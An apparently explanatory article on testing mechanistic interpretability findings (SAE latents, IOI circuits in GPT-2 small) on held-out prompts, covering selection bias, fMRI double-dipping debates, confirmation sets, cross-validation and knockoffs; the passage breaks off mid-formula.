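# Testing Interpretability Findings on Held-Out Prompts

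## What features and circuits are and how they are found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, using the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. In language models, researchers often look for features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that represents some property of the text, such as the presence of a person's name. A *circuit* is a small part of the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on some task. Researchers usually find both by running the model on a set of prompts, called the discovery set, and examining its internal numbers. Held-out testing means checking the finding on prompts that played no part in choosing, tuning or describing it. Statisticians have long asked for this kind of check on predictive models, but practice in interpretability varies.

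### Inside the model

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running total that starts as the token's list of numbers and that every layer adds to. The additions come from *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the numbers at a single position. The stream at any layer therefore equals the starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this property central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. After the last layer,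 the model converts the total into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

*Activations* are the values these parts take on a given prompt. They change from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. What a researcher learns from activations therefore applies, at first, to the prompts that produced them.

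Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. The best-known test case is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

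Researchers generate such prompts with a program, so producing many of them takes little effort. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 *templates*, sentence patterns with slots, like "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to". Their program filled the slots at random from 100 first names and a short list of common places and objects, and it could put the two opening names in either order. They averaged the model's performance over 100,000 prompts, all generated from those 15 templates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses 43 templates, 166 names, 319 objects and 247 places.

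The usual measure of success is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zero means the model gives both names the same probability, and a positive value means it gives the correct name a higher one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The model's measured performance on IOI differs between studies. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. On the benchmark's prompts, it produced the right name 92% of the time when any word in the vocabulary could be the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's features on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Some of that spread probably comes from the scoring rule, but the prompts also differ, because in practice "the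 IOI task" always means a particular set of prompts.

### From activations to a labelled feature

Early work tried to interpret single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. A popular hypothesis is that models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so properties have to share neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions in activation space, which can involve many neurons at once. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must both predict the presence of a concept and causally influence how the model expresses it. Testing for causal influence requires an intervention, and most labelling work gathers evidence only that the activation predicts the concept.

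The standard tool for finding candidates is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small additional network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = f(W_e h + b_e)  and  ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d),

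where f and g are simple fixed functions. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that ĥ stays close to h while nearly every entry of z is zero. Each entry of z is one *latent*. The SAE in *DECODE* (2026), for instance, splits a residual stream of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 latents. Only a handful are active at any moment. A latent comes without a name, since nobody told the SAE what to look for, and it is at this stage a candidate feature and no more.

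To name a latent, a researcher looks at the text on which it activates. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated this procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their pipeline first runs a large body of text through the model and records how strongly each latent activates at each token. A latent that never activates on this text cannot get a label, so the choice of text affects the results. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on a different collection closer to the SAE's training data.

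For each latent, the researcher then sorts snippets of text by activation and picks some to read, traditionally from the top of the list. This choice affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of what else activates the latent. Labels based on examples from every level of activation can be too broad to mean much.

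In this pipeline, another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and writes a label for the latent. For one latent that activated on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", it wrote a label about directional movement, return and reversal. A further model then grades the label by using it to guess which snippets activate the latent.

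A researcher studying a particular task can run the same steps on prompts for that task. Suppose a latent in GPT-2 small activates strongly on the second "John" in every IOI prompt. It might represent a repeated name, any repeated word, or a person who is about to do something. All three occur together in every IOI template, so testing more IOI prompts can't show which one the latent represents, and the researcher will label it with the first description that comes to mind.

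### From a task to a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node, because whatever one component adds to the residual stream is available to all later components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, preferably a very small one. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

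Finding out whether a component matters requires interfering with it. *Ablation* removes its activation, for example by setting it to zero or to an average. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with the one from another prompt, and takes three runs of the model, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, lay out:

1. Run the original, clean prompt and store every activation.
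2. Run a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the task needs, and store those activations too.
3. Run the clean prompt again with one activation swapped for its corrupted value, and see how far the output moves.

For IOI, the corrupted prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name repeats, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. If replacing a single edge's value with its value from this prompt lowers the logit difference, that edge matters for telling the two names apart. An edge that only helps the model expect *some* name may show no effect, since a name should come next in both prompts. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines much of what the task is, as Mueller and colleagues emphasize.

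Patching every edge separately takes more than thirty thousand runs per prompt. *Edge attribution patching*, from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.

Here z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′_u is its output on the corrupted one. L is the loss, which for IOI is the negated logit difference, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to v changes. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this rate. This is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the loss does not change linearly with the input. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates matched the real patching effects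 only weakly, with an R² of 0.27. Hanna and colleagues improved the estimates by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, a version of this refinement did best on average.

Either method gives one score per edge per prompt. The researcher averages each edge's scores over the prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages, so the selection depends heavily on the make-up of the discovery set. For example, an edge with an effect of 0.3 on a third of the prompts and none on the others has an average of 0.10, which ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.12 on every prompt. If half of the prompts had been of the type where the first edge matters, its average would have been 0.15 and it would have ranked above the second. Some researchers skip the averaging and trace a circuit for one prompt, in which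 case the selection depends on that prompt alone.

Researchers also have to decide how many of the ranked edges to keep. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score, usually 80% or more, on a held-out test set. Those test prompts have then helped to choose the circuit, so strictly speaking they no longer count as held out. Researchers may also repeat the whole process with a slightly different dataset or level of detail "until they are satisfied with the explanation", according to Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The published prompts may therefore be the last of several sets they tried.

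### Faithfulness

The score in question is *faithfulness*: how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated or patched. Rai and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues, define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty)).

In this formula, m is the average logit difference over a set of prompts, G is the full model, and C is the model with only the circuit's edges left clean. "Empty" is the model with no clean edges, which amounts to running it on the corrupted prompts.

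Suppose the full model averages 3.6 on a set of IOI prompts, the empty circuit 0.1 and the candidate circuit 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. It is 1 when the candidate circuit's average equals the full model's and 0 when it equals the empty circuit's.

Scores can be above 1 or below 0. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that make the right name less likely. A circuit without them might average 4.3, for a score of 1.2, and would describe the model worse than a circuit that scores 1. A negative score means that the circuit does worse than no circuit. Because m is an average, a circuit that scores 0.80 can still pick the wrong name on some prompts.

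Published figures are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads achieve 87% of the model's performance, but they calculated this from the gap between circuit and model (0.46 out of 3.56) without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. They also used mean ablation, with averages computed separately for each template over prompts with three unrelated names, so the templates affect the measurement as well as the search. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score significantly.

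Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into taking the network apart, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. A faithfulness score or a grade for a label is meant to provide the validation. If it comes from the discovery set, researchers have used the same prompts to select the finding and to evaluate it, which statisticians call double dipping. A fresh sample might also have led them to a different circuit. People who read that GPT-2 small has a circuit for IOI, or that some latent represents repeated names, will naturally assume that this applies to sentences nobody has run through the model. Which claims about new inputs can a finding chosen this way support?

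## How choosing and testing on the same prompts produces false findings

An average over a sample of prompts depends partly on chance. A latent that is equally active on two kinds of text overall will still have a higher average on one of them in any particular hundred prompts. This does little harm if a researcher picked the latent in advance, because chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. But researchers usually score thousands of latents and keep the one with the highest score, which is likely to be one whose score was raised by chance.

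### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a researcher scores a number of candidates on the discovery set. The measured score of candidate i is

x_i = θ_i + ε_i.

Here θ_i is the true effect, the average over all the prompts the researcher wants to make a claim about. The sampling error ε_i is the difference between the average over the discovery set and θ_i. Each candidate's errors average to zero over many hypothetical discovery sets. The researcher keeps the candidate w with the highest measured score.

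The highest score on the list is never lower than the score of the candidate that is truly best, so on average it is at least as high as the best true effect. The winner's true effect can't be higher than that. In symbols,

E[x_w] ≥ max θ_i ≥ E[θ_w],

where E stands for the average over many discovery sets. The winner's measured score is therefore too high on average, unless one candidate is so far ahead that it would win on practically any sample. Nothing in this argument requires the errors to follow a normal distribution or the candidates to be unrelated to each other.

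The winning candidate's error on fresh prompts had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero, and the candidate's expected score on those prompts equals its true effect. If no candidate has a true effect, the winning score on the discovery set is entirely error.

Choosing and testing on the same prompts also exaggerates real effects. Suppose 100 latents all respond more strongly to one class of prompts, each by 0.5, and the standard error (the typical size of ε) is 0.2. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest measured difference among the 100 will be about 1.0, twice the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most.

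### A search through 16,384 latents

The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. A researcher has an SAE with 16,384 latents and wants one that separates true statements from false ones. The discovery set has 50 of each, and each latent's score is the difference between its average activations on the two classes. Suppose that no latent really separates the classes, that every latent's activation has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and that the errors are normal and independent.

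1. An average over 50 prompts has a variance of 1/50. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04, so its standard error is √0.04 = 0.2.
2. Let p(z) be the chance that one latent's difference is more than z standard errors from zero, in either direction. The chance that all 16,384 stay within z is (1 − p(z))^16,384.
3. That chance is one half when p(z) is about 0.000042, or 1 in 24,000. For a normal distribution this means z = 4.09. Half of all such searches will therefore turn up a latent that differs by more than 4.09 standard errors.
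4. The largest difference has a longer tail on the high side, which puts its mean a little above its median, at about 4.13 standard errors. Multiplied by 0.2, this comes to 0.83 standard deviations.

The researcher can expect to find a latent whose average activations on true and false statements differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. A significance test that doesn't account for the search gives this difference a p-value of about 0.00004, even though the latent's expected difference on new prompts is zero.

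Actual latents don't meet these assumptions. Many respond to related things, so their errors are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky result. Latents are also inactive on most text and occasionally very active, which produces extreme averages more often than a normal distribution would. So 0.8 is only a guide to how big the problem can be.

The table repeats this calculation with other numbers to show how the bias depends on the search. The second column gives the expected largest difference, measured in standard errors, and the remaining columns give it in standard deviations for different numbers of prompts per class. No candidate has a true effect in any of these cases.

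| Candidates | Standard errors | 50 prompts | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (the attention heads in GPT-2 small) | 2.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 4.1 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 131,072 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The bias depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of candidates. Using a hundred times as many prompts cuts the bias to a tenth, while going from 144 candidates to 131,072 raises it by only 60%. Even a search through a few dozen candidates is therefore unsafe.

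Whether a bias is negligible depends on the size of the effect. With 5,000 prompts per class, an error of 0.08 hardly matters for a latent with a true difference of 1, but it could account for most of a measured difference of 0.1. Even with 50 prompts per class, the search would select a latent with a true difference of 2 nearly every time, and that latent's score would be close to unbiased.

However, using more prompts does not correct the p-value. The best of 16,384 useless latents is about 4.1 standard errors from zero at any sample size, so a test that ignores the search will give about as small a p-value with 50,000 prompts as with 50.

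### How neuroscience met the problem

In 2009, neuroscientists argued publicly about choosing and testing on the same data. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers look for voxels that respond to what the person in the scanner is doing, much as interpretability researchers look for latents that respond to a kind of prompt.

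In the most famous demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, so about eight should have passed by chance. Sixteen passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

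Many published studies skipped this correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals and found that 60% to 75% had used it, depending on the journal. At one conference poster session, 9 out of 42 studies had used it. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

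In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that two noisy measures can't correlate perfectly, even if the things they measure do. From how consistent personality scales and fMRI readings are when repeated, they estimated that the correlation between the two could reach at most about 0.74. Yet one study had reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and activity in one part of the brain.

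Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 such articles had been calculated, and received answers for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on random numbers for 10 imaginary subjects with 10,000 voxels each, and it produced correlations of around 0.8. The scatterplots were tidy too, because the procedure keeps voxels whose noise happens to line up with the personality measure. A chart of a latent's activations on the prompts used to choose it will look tidy for the same reason.

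In another example, they searched 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange for those whose prices over ten trading days had best tracked the temperature on an Alaskan island. Their average correlation was −0.87, but it would be no use for predicting prices.

The article drew several replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step way to find regions with reliable correlations, and said the published plots only described the result. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, said the argument was overstated and its main points were already familiar. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined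 with strict thresholds.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* that none of the critics denied the inflation. The defence that the numbers were only descriptive is also hard to reconcile with how researchers had used them. One article compared such a correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained 74% of the variance in a trait, while a questionnaire explained 16%. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in the survey, 66 came from analyses that used the same data for selection and measurement. Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis with separate data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. The lower correlation is still substantial, but it explains less than half as much of the variance.

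### Double dipping

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined double dipping beyond correlations. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one analysis in which the selection could distort the result. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The distortion might be small or might not affect a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

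One of their examples is especially relevant to interpretability because it includes a test set. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all of the data to select voxels that distinguished between any two conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but it did about equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

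The researchers had used the test half to help choose the voxels, so it was no longer independent. When they selected voxels from the training half alone, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also dropped to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Nobody could have told from the original scores which of these two findings was real. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by ranking latents on every available prompt and then setting some of those prompts aside to train and test a classifier on the top-ranked latents.

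Combining candidates makes false findings more likely. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a linear classifier using 100 voxels can perfectly separate 100 brain scans, whatever their labels, unless the scans line up in some special way. A residual stream with 3,584 numbers per token gives a classifier far more values to fit. Perfect accuracy on 100 discovery prompts would therefore be no evidence that the stream contains the property in question. Choosing a set of latents is a milder form of the same problem, since each latent's weight can only be one or zero.

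Reusing data is harmful only if the luck that helps a candidate get selected also affects the number the researcher reports afterwards. Suppose a researcher keeps the latents that are most active over both classes combined, then tests whether they differ between the classes. If the errors are independent and equal in size, and each class has the same number of prompts, the selection favours neither class. With 80 prompts in one class and 20 in the other, it favours the smaller class. The average over 20 prompts is noisier, so latents that have a high average on that class by luck are more likely to be selected, which biases the later comparison towards it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers to demonstrate that a selection can't bias the result, rather than assume this because they can't see how it would.

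The problem still occurs in brain imaging. In *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) analysed neural networks that use the same noisy table of brain connections both to decide which regions to average together and as the data to average. In their equations, this reuse adds terms that link the choice of regions to the noise. The terms vanish when the choice comes from data with independent noise.

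### Correcting for many tests is not enough

Bennett and colleagues noted that the salmon and the inflated correlations illustrate different errors. The error with the salmon was running thousands of tests with a threshold meant for one. Nobody then measured how strongly the sixteen voxels responded. Double dipping happens at that later step, when researchers estimate the strength of an effect from the same data they used to find it.

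A correction for multiple comparisons deals with the first error. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents, this gives about 0.000003, so a latent has to differ by about 4.67 standard errors to pass. The best useless latent averages 4.13 standard errors, which is below that cutoff, and only about one search in twenty would produce a false positive.

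Scores that survive the correction can still be too high. Suppose a latent has a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is 4 standard errors with 50 prompts per class. It passes the corrected threshold only about a quarter of the time, when chance has raised its score. Its measured difference then averages 1.05, which overstates the true difference by about 30%. A stricter threshold or a smaller sample would increase the overstatement, which is Yarkoni's point about small studies. This is consistent with Vul and colleagues' explanation, since both describe the effect of selecting only scores raised by chance.

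Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that the leftover bias can create a new false finding. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. There was no true difference between A and B, so a valid test at the 5% level should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs was significant in 20. The search had found the right region, but it included some voxels at the edge because noise had raised their measured response to A.

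A researcher might find a latent by comparing French text with English, then use the same French prompts to argue that it responds more to French than to Spanish. Even if the latent does represent French, the search may have selected it partly because it happened to activate strongly on those particular prompts, which would exaggerate the difference between French and Spanish.

### Whether a deterministic network has any noise

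Choosing and testing on the same prompts can also produce false findings in language models, even though their activations have almost no measurement noise. A brain scanner can give a different reading for the same person an hour later, but running the same prompt through GPT-2 small twice gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Researchers can also read every activation in the network, while a voxel combines signals from a great many neurons. An average activation over 100 prompts is therefore exact for those prompts, but it would probably differ for another 100, so the search can still pick up sampling error.

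The average is exact for those 100 prompts, but they are a sample of the sentences that a claim about the latent covers. With different names or places, the average would have been different. This difference is the sampling error ε in the derivation, and it can occur even when the instrument works correctly.

In brain imaging, error comes from both measurement and variation between people. In their reply to critics, Vul and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations included measurement error but not variation between people. They add that a result meant to hold for people in general may need to be tested on different people, not only on further scans of the same ones. A deterministic network has no measurement error, but its results still vary between prompts, just as brain imaging results vary between people.

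In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose treating every explanation of a network as an estimate, with some uncertainty, from a finite set of observations. They think sampling is only part of the problem, partly because several methods also produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

The objection does hold in some cases. If a researcher claims only that a latent separated these particular 100 prompts, there is no sampling error because the claim doesn't extend to other prompts. There is also none if a researcher tests a toy network that adds two digits on all 100 possible inputs. Programs that fill in templates can generate enough prompts to make sampling error very small. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 randomly generated prompts to measure performance on the IOI task. With that many prompts, the average of scores with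 a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of about 0.003. Selection bias would be negligible at that size, as long as the claim covers only prompts that the program can generate.

### Whether causal evidence is exempt

Another defence is that ablation is an experiment, while Vul and colleagues were criticising correlations. A correlation between a brain region and a personality trait may have many explanations. But if removing an attention head lowers the logit difference on a prompt, then the head affected the output on that prompt, however much searching it took to find the head.

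A circuit claim usually concerns the average effect over a task, and selection can distort an average even when every measurement is exact. Suppose that ablating any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 1 on a fifth of all prompts and has no effect on the rest, and that the affected prompts vary independently from head to head. Every head then has a true average effect of 0.2. A researcher ablates each head in turn on 20 prompts and keeps the one with the largest average effect.

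A typical head will have an effect on 4 of the 20 prompts, but the luckiest of the 144 will have one on about 9. The researcher will report an average effect of about 0.46 for that head, more than twice the true figure of 0.2, and will rank it above 143 heads that matter exactly as much. This happens even though all 2,880 ablations were correct. On 20 new prompts, the head's expected effect is 0.2.

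Selection can also make an effect that averages zero look positive or negative. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. If the discovery set happens to contain more prompts of the first type, the head will appear to help with the task. It does help on those prompts, so the causal evidence is valid for them, but it doesn't support a general claim about what the head does.

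A circuit search chooses among thousands of edges at once, keeping those with the largest effects on the discovery prompts. The resulting circuit therefore tends to be more faithful on those prompts than on new ones, and the size of the gap depends on how much each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

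## How a confirmation set of prompts is built and used

A confirmation set is a group of prompts that a researcher sets aside before a project begins and keeps for one planned test. Because these prompts had no influence on the finding, measuring it on them avoids selection bias. Setting them aside at the start is standard practice because, by the end, the researcher has usually looked at most of the dataset and adjusted the claim several times, so few untouched prompts are left.

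### The procedure step by step

Take the researcher from the previous section, who is searching 16,384 latents for one that separates true statements from false ones. With a confirmation set, the project would go like this:

1. State the claim and the population of prompts it covers. The researcher might look for a latent that is more active on false statements than on true ones, and limit the claim to one-sentence English statements about geography.
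2. Split the prompts at random into three parts before running any of them through the model.
3. Search the first part, the discovery set. Any method will do here, including hunches.
4. Tune on the second part. The researcher compares the leading candidates, decides how to combine activations from several tokens, and settles the wording of the claim. For a circuit, this is the time to decide how many edges to keep.
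5. Freeze the finding and the pass mark. The researcher writes down which latent the claim concerns, how to compute its score, which statistical test to run and what result will count as a pass.
6. Open the confirmation set, run the test once, and report the result whatever it is.

Researchers often mislabel the second part as a "held-out" test set. If they use scores on that set to choose a circuit's size, they are tuning on it. The circuit's score there is likely to be a little too high, because they stopped at the first size that reached their threshold.

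Statistical significance alone is a low pass mark when there are many prompts. With 50,000 per class, even a difference of 0.013 standard deviations is significant. The researcher could instead require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie above 0.3 standard deviations, or require the latent to beat a simpler predictor, such as the length of the statement.

If the latent fails, the researcher may read the confirmation prompts to work out why. Those prompts then become discovery data, and any revised claim must be tested on new ones. A researcher who can't choose between ten final candidates may test all ten, provided the plan includes this and the significance threshold for each is a tenth of the usual 0.05.

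Other people will only trust a frozen plan if they can see that it was frozen before the test, so researchers can publish the plan, with a date, before they open the confirmation set. This is called pre-registration. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for behavioural experiments on language models, and most of it would suit interpretability too. Researchers who use it report the exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the rules for excluding data, and a history of the pilot runs.

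Pre-registration spread through psychology during the field's replication crisis. In 2015, a large project repeated published studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro notes that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is expected if pre-registration reduces bias, but researchers who pre-register may also study different questions.

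### Related prompts must stay on one side

A random split protects the test only if the prompts are unrelated. Suppose the dataset contains both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra". A latent that responds to Australia will respond to both. If one sentence is in the discovery set and the other is in the confirmation set, any coincidence that helped select the latent will also help it pass the test, a problem machine learning researchers call leakage.

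In the search from the previous section, the best of 16,384 latents with no true effect shows a difference of about 0.83 on 50 discovery prompts per class. If half of the confirmation prompts are near-copies of discovery prompts, about half of that difference, or 0.41, will carry over to the confirmation set. With 50 prompts per class, a difference of 0.39 is enough to pass an ordinary 5% test, so this latent would pass about half of the time.

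Splitting by group instead of by prompt keeps all versions of a fact, or all sentences from one document, on the same side. For the IOI prompts in the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues sorted the templates, names, objects and places into four separate groups and generated each of the four splits from its own group. A circuit that depends on a quirk of the name "Mary", or of one sentence pattern, therefore can't benefit from that quirk on the test prompts.

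How strictly to separate the prompts depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a circuit works on sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, new sentences from those templates are a fair test. If the claim is about indirect objects in general, the templates themselves are a sample, and the test needs templates that the search didn't use. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), an SAE study, used the narrower kind of test. For each model, it had 250 prompts in each of seven domains, used the first 200 in each domain to find features, and held back the other 50. The held-back prompts can show whether a feature works on new requests in those seven domains, but not whether it works in other domains.

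Confirmation prompts can also leak into the analysis in less obvious ways. If a researcher computes the averages for mean ablation over the whole dataset, those averages include the confirmation prompts. A researcher who has read the confirmation prompts may also unintentionally word the claim to fit them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that nothing from the evaluation data has entered training, tuning or prompt design. Where leakage is plausible, it recommends confirming the result on a stricter holdout and disclosing how the data could have leaked.

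### Cross-validation rates a procedure

Researchers with few prompts often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the prompts into five parts, run the entire search on four of them and test the result on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested on each part once, then average the five scores. This uses every prompt for both searching and testing, but never for both in the same round. The statistician Mervyn Stone wrote the classic paper on the method in 1974.

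The average describes the search procedure, because each round may select a different latent. Suppose latent 812 is selected in three of the five rounds, two other latents are selected once each, and the average difference on the left-out parts is 0.4. The researcher can expect a search like this to find a latent with a true difference of roughly 0.4. Reporting 0.4 as the score of latent 812 would be a mistake, because the researcher prefers that latent for being selected most often, and every prompt helped determine the selections, so none is left for an independent test.

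David Cox analysed the alternative, data splitting, in 1975. The researcher uses one part of the data to choose a hypothesis and the other part to test it. The search happens only once, so a pass is evidence for the particular latent it selected.

Cross-validation and similar schemes are useful for questions about a method. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuit-finding methods by running each with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, then evaluating the resulting circuits on separate prompts. A single circuit would have been a poor basis for this comparison. A researcher can also cross-validate within the discovery prompts, for example to choose between two SAEs, and still keep a confirmation set for testing a latent from the chosen SAE.

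### Accounting for the search instead of splitting

Holding prompts back weakens the search, so statisticians have developed methods, such as the Bonferroni correction, that use all the data and adjust for the selection. The Bonferroni correction requires an accurate count of the tests. This is easy if the researcher scored 16,384 latents once, but much harder if they also tried three layers, two SAEs and several ways of combining activations, and have forgotten most of the attempts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, lists multiple-testing frameworks for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make.

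Selective inference tests the winning score while accounting for the fact that it was chosen for being the highest. Suppose the top latent scores 4.3 standard errors and the runner-up 4.0. An ordinary two-sided test gives the winner a p-value of 0.00002, but the winner had to score above 4.0 to be chosen. If the errors are independent and normal, the corrected p-value is the chance that a latent with no effect exceeds 4.3, divided by the chance that it exceeds 4.0. This comes to 0.27, which is too large to count as evidence of an effect. If the winner had scored 6.0 with the same runner-up, the p-value would have been 0.00003. The method needs a precise mathematical description of how the researcher made the selection, so it can be used if they ranked the latents and took the top one, but not if they read some examples and picked one they liked.

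The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, lets researchers consult held-out data many times. The researcher can query the held-out prompts only through a program. For each query, such as the average difference for latent 812, the program compares the results on the discovery and held-out prompts. If they roughly agree, it returns the discovery result, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the held-out prompts. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these disagreements, the researcher needs new data. The noise has to hide the influence of any single prompt, so the method works best with thousands of held-out prompts.

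#### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false findings among everything a method selects. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used them to look for SAE latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The SAE was for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the data were 4,096 labelled snippets from reviews.

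For each latent, the method generates an artificial partner, the knockoff. It consists of random numbers with the same pattern of correlations to the other latents, generated without any use of the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the latents and knockoffs together. Latent j gets the score

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

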